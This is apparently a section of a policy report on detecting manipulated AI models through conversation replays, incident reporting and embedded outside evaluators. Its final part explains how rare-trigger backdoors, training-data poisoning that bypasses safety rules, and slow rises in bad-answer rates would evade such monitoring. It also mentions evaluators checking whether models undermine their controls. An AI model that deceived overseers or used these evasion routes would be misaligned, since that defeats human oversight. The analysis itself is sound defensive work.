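OpenAI's study is the closest existing counterpart to this design. Williams and colleagues reran about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 on newer models to predict how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur after release. Software removed names and other identifying details, and the researchers published only overall rates.

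When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the reruns predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Where the researchers could compare the reruns with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the reruns were right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%, little better than guessing. The predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that nothing would change worked about as well overall. Many of its rates were close to those of GPT-5.2, and the reruns had a constant bias that mattered most for rates that hardly changed.

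The study therefore supplies fixed definitions, real conversations, counts of use and comparisons between versions. It doesn't supply narrow cells, because each of its 20 categories covers all topics. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour found in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The manipulation in the worked example adds one bad answer per 1.25 million conversations. A sample of 1.3 million would contain about 13 conversations about the medicine and one or two bad answers, so the study would almost certainly have missed the manipulation.

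This limit applies to rates across all conversations, so sorting them by topic first would avoid much of it. Among conversations about the medicine, the manipulated model gives bad answers 10% of the time. The same software could easily measure that rate if given a few hundred of those conversations.

The sample also misses some of the most likely targets. For privacy reasons, it included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, the coding tool Codex, and the programming interface that other companies' software uses to access the models. Most of the damage in Banerjee and Aarne's fictional attack on American software would probably occur in those places.

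Coding sessions are harder to replay because the model runs programs and reads files as it works, but OpenAI has tried it with 120,000 sessions from its own employees, using a second model to imitate the files and programs. When another model was shown a real session and an imitation, it mistook the imitation for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Outsiders can do some of this. OpenAI repeated its study with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. That would be accurate enough to detect a fivefold increase in a cell, provided WildChat contained enough conversations from that cell.

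### Incident reports and the law

Some harms appear only after the conversation has ended, such as a break-in through code that a model wrote months earlier. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposed collecting such cases through a reporting system like those for medicines and aviation. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and dangerous failures. Users and other companies could voluntarily report anything else.

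To make honest reporting safe, the proposal would give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, unless they had been wilfully negligent. American aviation has a similar arrangement, in which pilots who report their own mistakes can avoid losing their licence. Gailmard and colleagues also want existing agencies to handle reports in their own fields, and researchers to have access to anonymised data.

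Such a system would combine evidence from many companies and could find harms that nobody had thought to define. But reports are hard to interpret without knowing how often people use a model for a given purpose, as Gailmard and colleagues point out. The government could solve this by requiring developers to supply those counts. Gailmard and colleagues also note that people can report only what they recognise as a harmful event. This limit is harder to fix when the harm is a slightly slanted answer.

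Laws already require some reports, as Gailmard and colleagues described in 2025. European data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to disclose a personal data breach. A 2022 American law will require critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours of learning about them, once the detailed rules take effect. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how the systems perform in use and to notify authorities of serious incidents.

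The AI Act comes closest to requiring monitoring, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Its reporting duties would mainly help after somebody had found a manipulation, because a company can't report a slant it doesn't know about.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, two companies have let outside evaluators work with their internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

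OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with METR and three other organisations. Their assignments are narrower:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's own monitoring may have missed.
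- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

These evaluators could supply parts of the design that outsiders normally can't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the evaluators can receive training data, source code and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. An investigation needs this material after an alarm. METR recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring, which is fairly close to using planted cases, and the two have provisionally agreed to do this again. But none of the assignments described involves counting bad answers to users by topic.

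Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the arrangement does not give access comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The lack of access to messages matters here because an insider who manipulated a model might well have left traces in them.

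The companies also control much of what the evaluators can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and Apollo Research and Transluce have similar rights at OpenAI. Readers can therefore know that evidence was removed, but they can't check the missing evidence.

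### Privacy, cost and control

Counting conversations by topic requires software to read private messages. Removing names helps, but a conversation about a rare disease in a language with few speakers may still identify the person. The team could publish only counts above some minimum and let people read individual answers only after an alarm. The safest option is to use prepared questions in the most sensitive categories, but then the team would not see the answers users receive there.

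Cost seems a smaller obstacle. If the judging model cost a tenth of a cent per conversation (an invented price), judging 10 million conversations a day would cost $10,000, or about $3.7 million a year. A cheaper program could first pick out the conversations that belong to a cell. If all 10,000 cells were as small as the one in the example and none overlapped, the judging model would then need to read only a tenth of the sample.

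The company has to do most of the counting, because only it has the conversations, the old versions and the training data. But it has a reason to prefer definitions that produce few alarms, and the attacker might be one of its employees. An outside body could approve the definitions, plant the test cases and receive every alarm at the same time as the company. To do this well, it would need continuous access, but OpenAI's current arrangements last for weeks or months.

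Some details should stay secret because, as Forethought points out, an attacker who knows how a company audits its models can adjust an attack until it passes the audit. The company could publish the general method and how often it misses planted cases, and share the exact list of cells only with the outside body.

### Manipulations that monitoring would miss

If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the sample, the backdoor doesn't change any of the counts. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories used to train DeepSeek-R1, and this text let users bypass the model's safety rules. Ordinary users would have no reason to type the trigger for such a backdoor. If an attacker used it once, against a single company, monitoring would record at most one extra bad answer.

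Open models that people run on their own computers produce no central record of their outputs. Anyone can test the published version with prepared questions or replay public conversations on it, but these tests don't show what happens after somebody downloads the model, trains it further and builds it into other software.

A patient attacker could also stay below the thresholds for a long time. If the rate of bad answers about the medicine rose from 2% to 3%, the cell would have 3 bad answers a day instead of 2. A monitor would need more than two months of data to have an 80% chance of detecting this, and by then the company might have replaced the model.

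The counts would also leave out harms that fit none of the definitions. A chatbot could mention every side effect on the label, and so pass every check in the example, but still recommend the medicine slightly more often than competing ones. The team would notice only if it also counted recommendations, or if the open-ended search or a user's complaint led someone to look.
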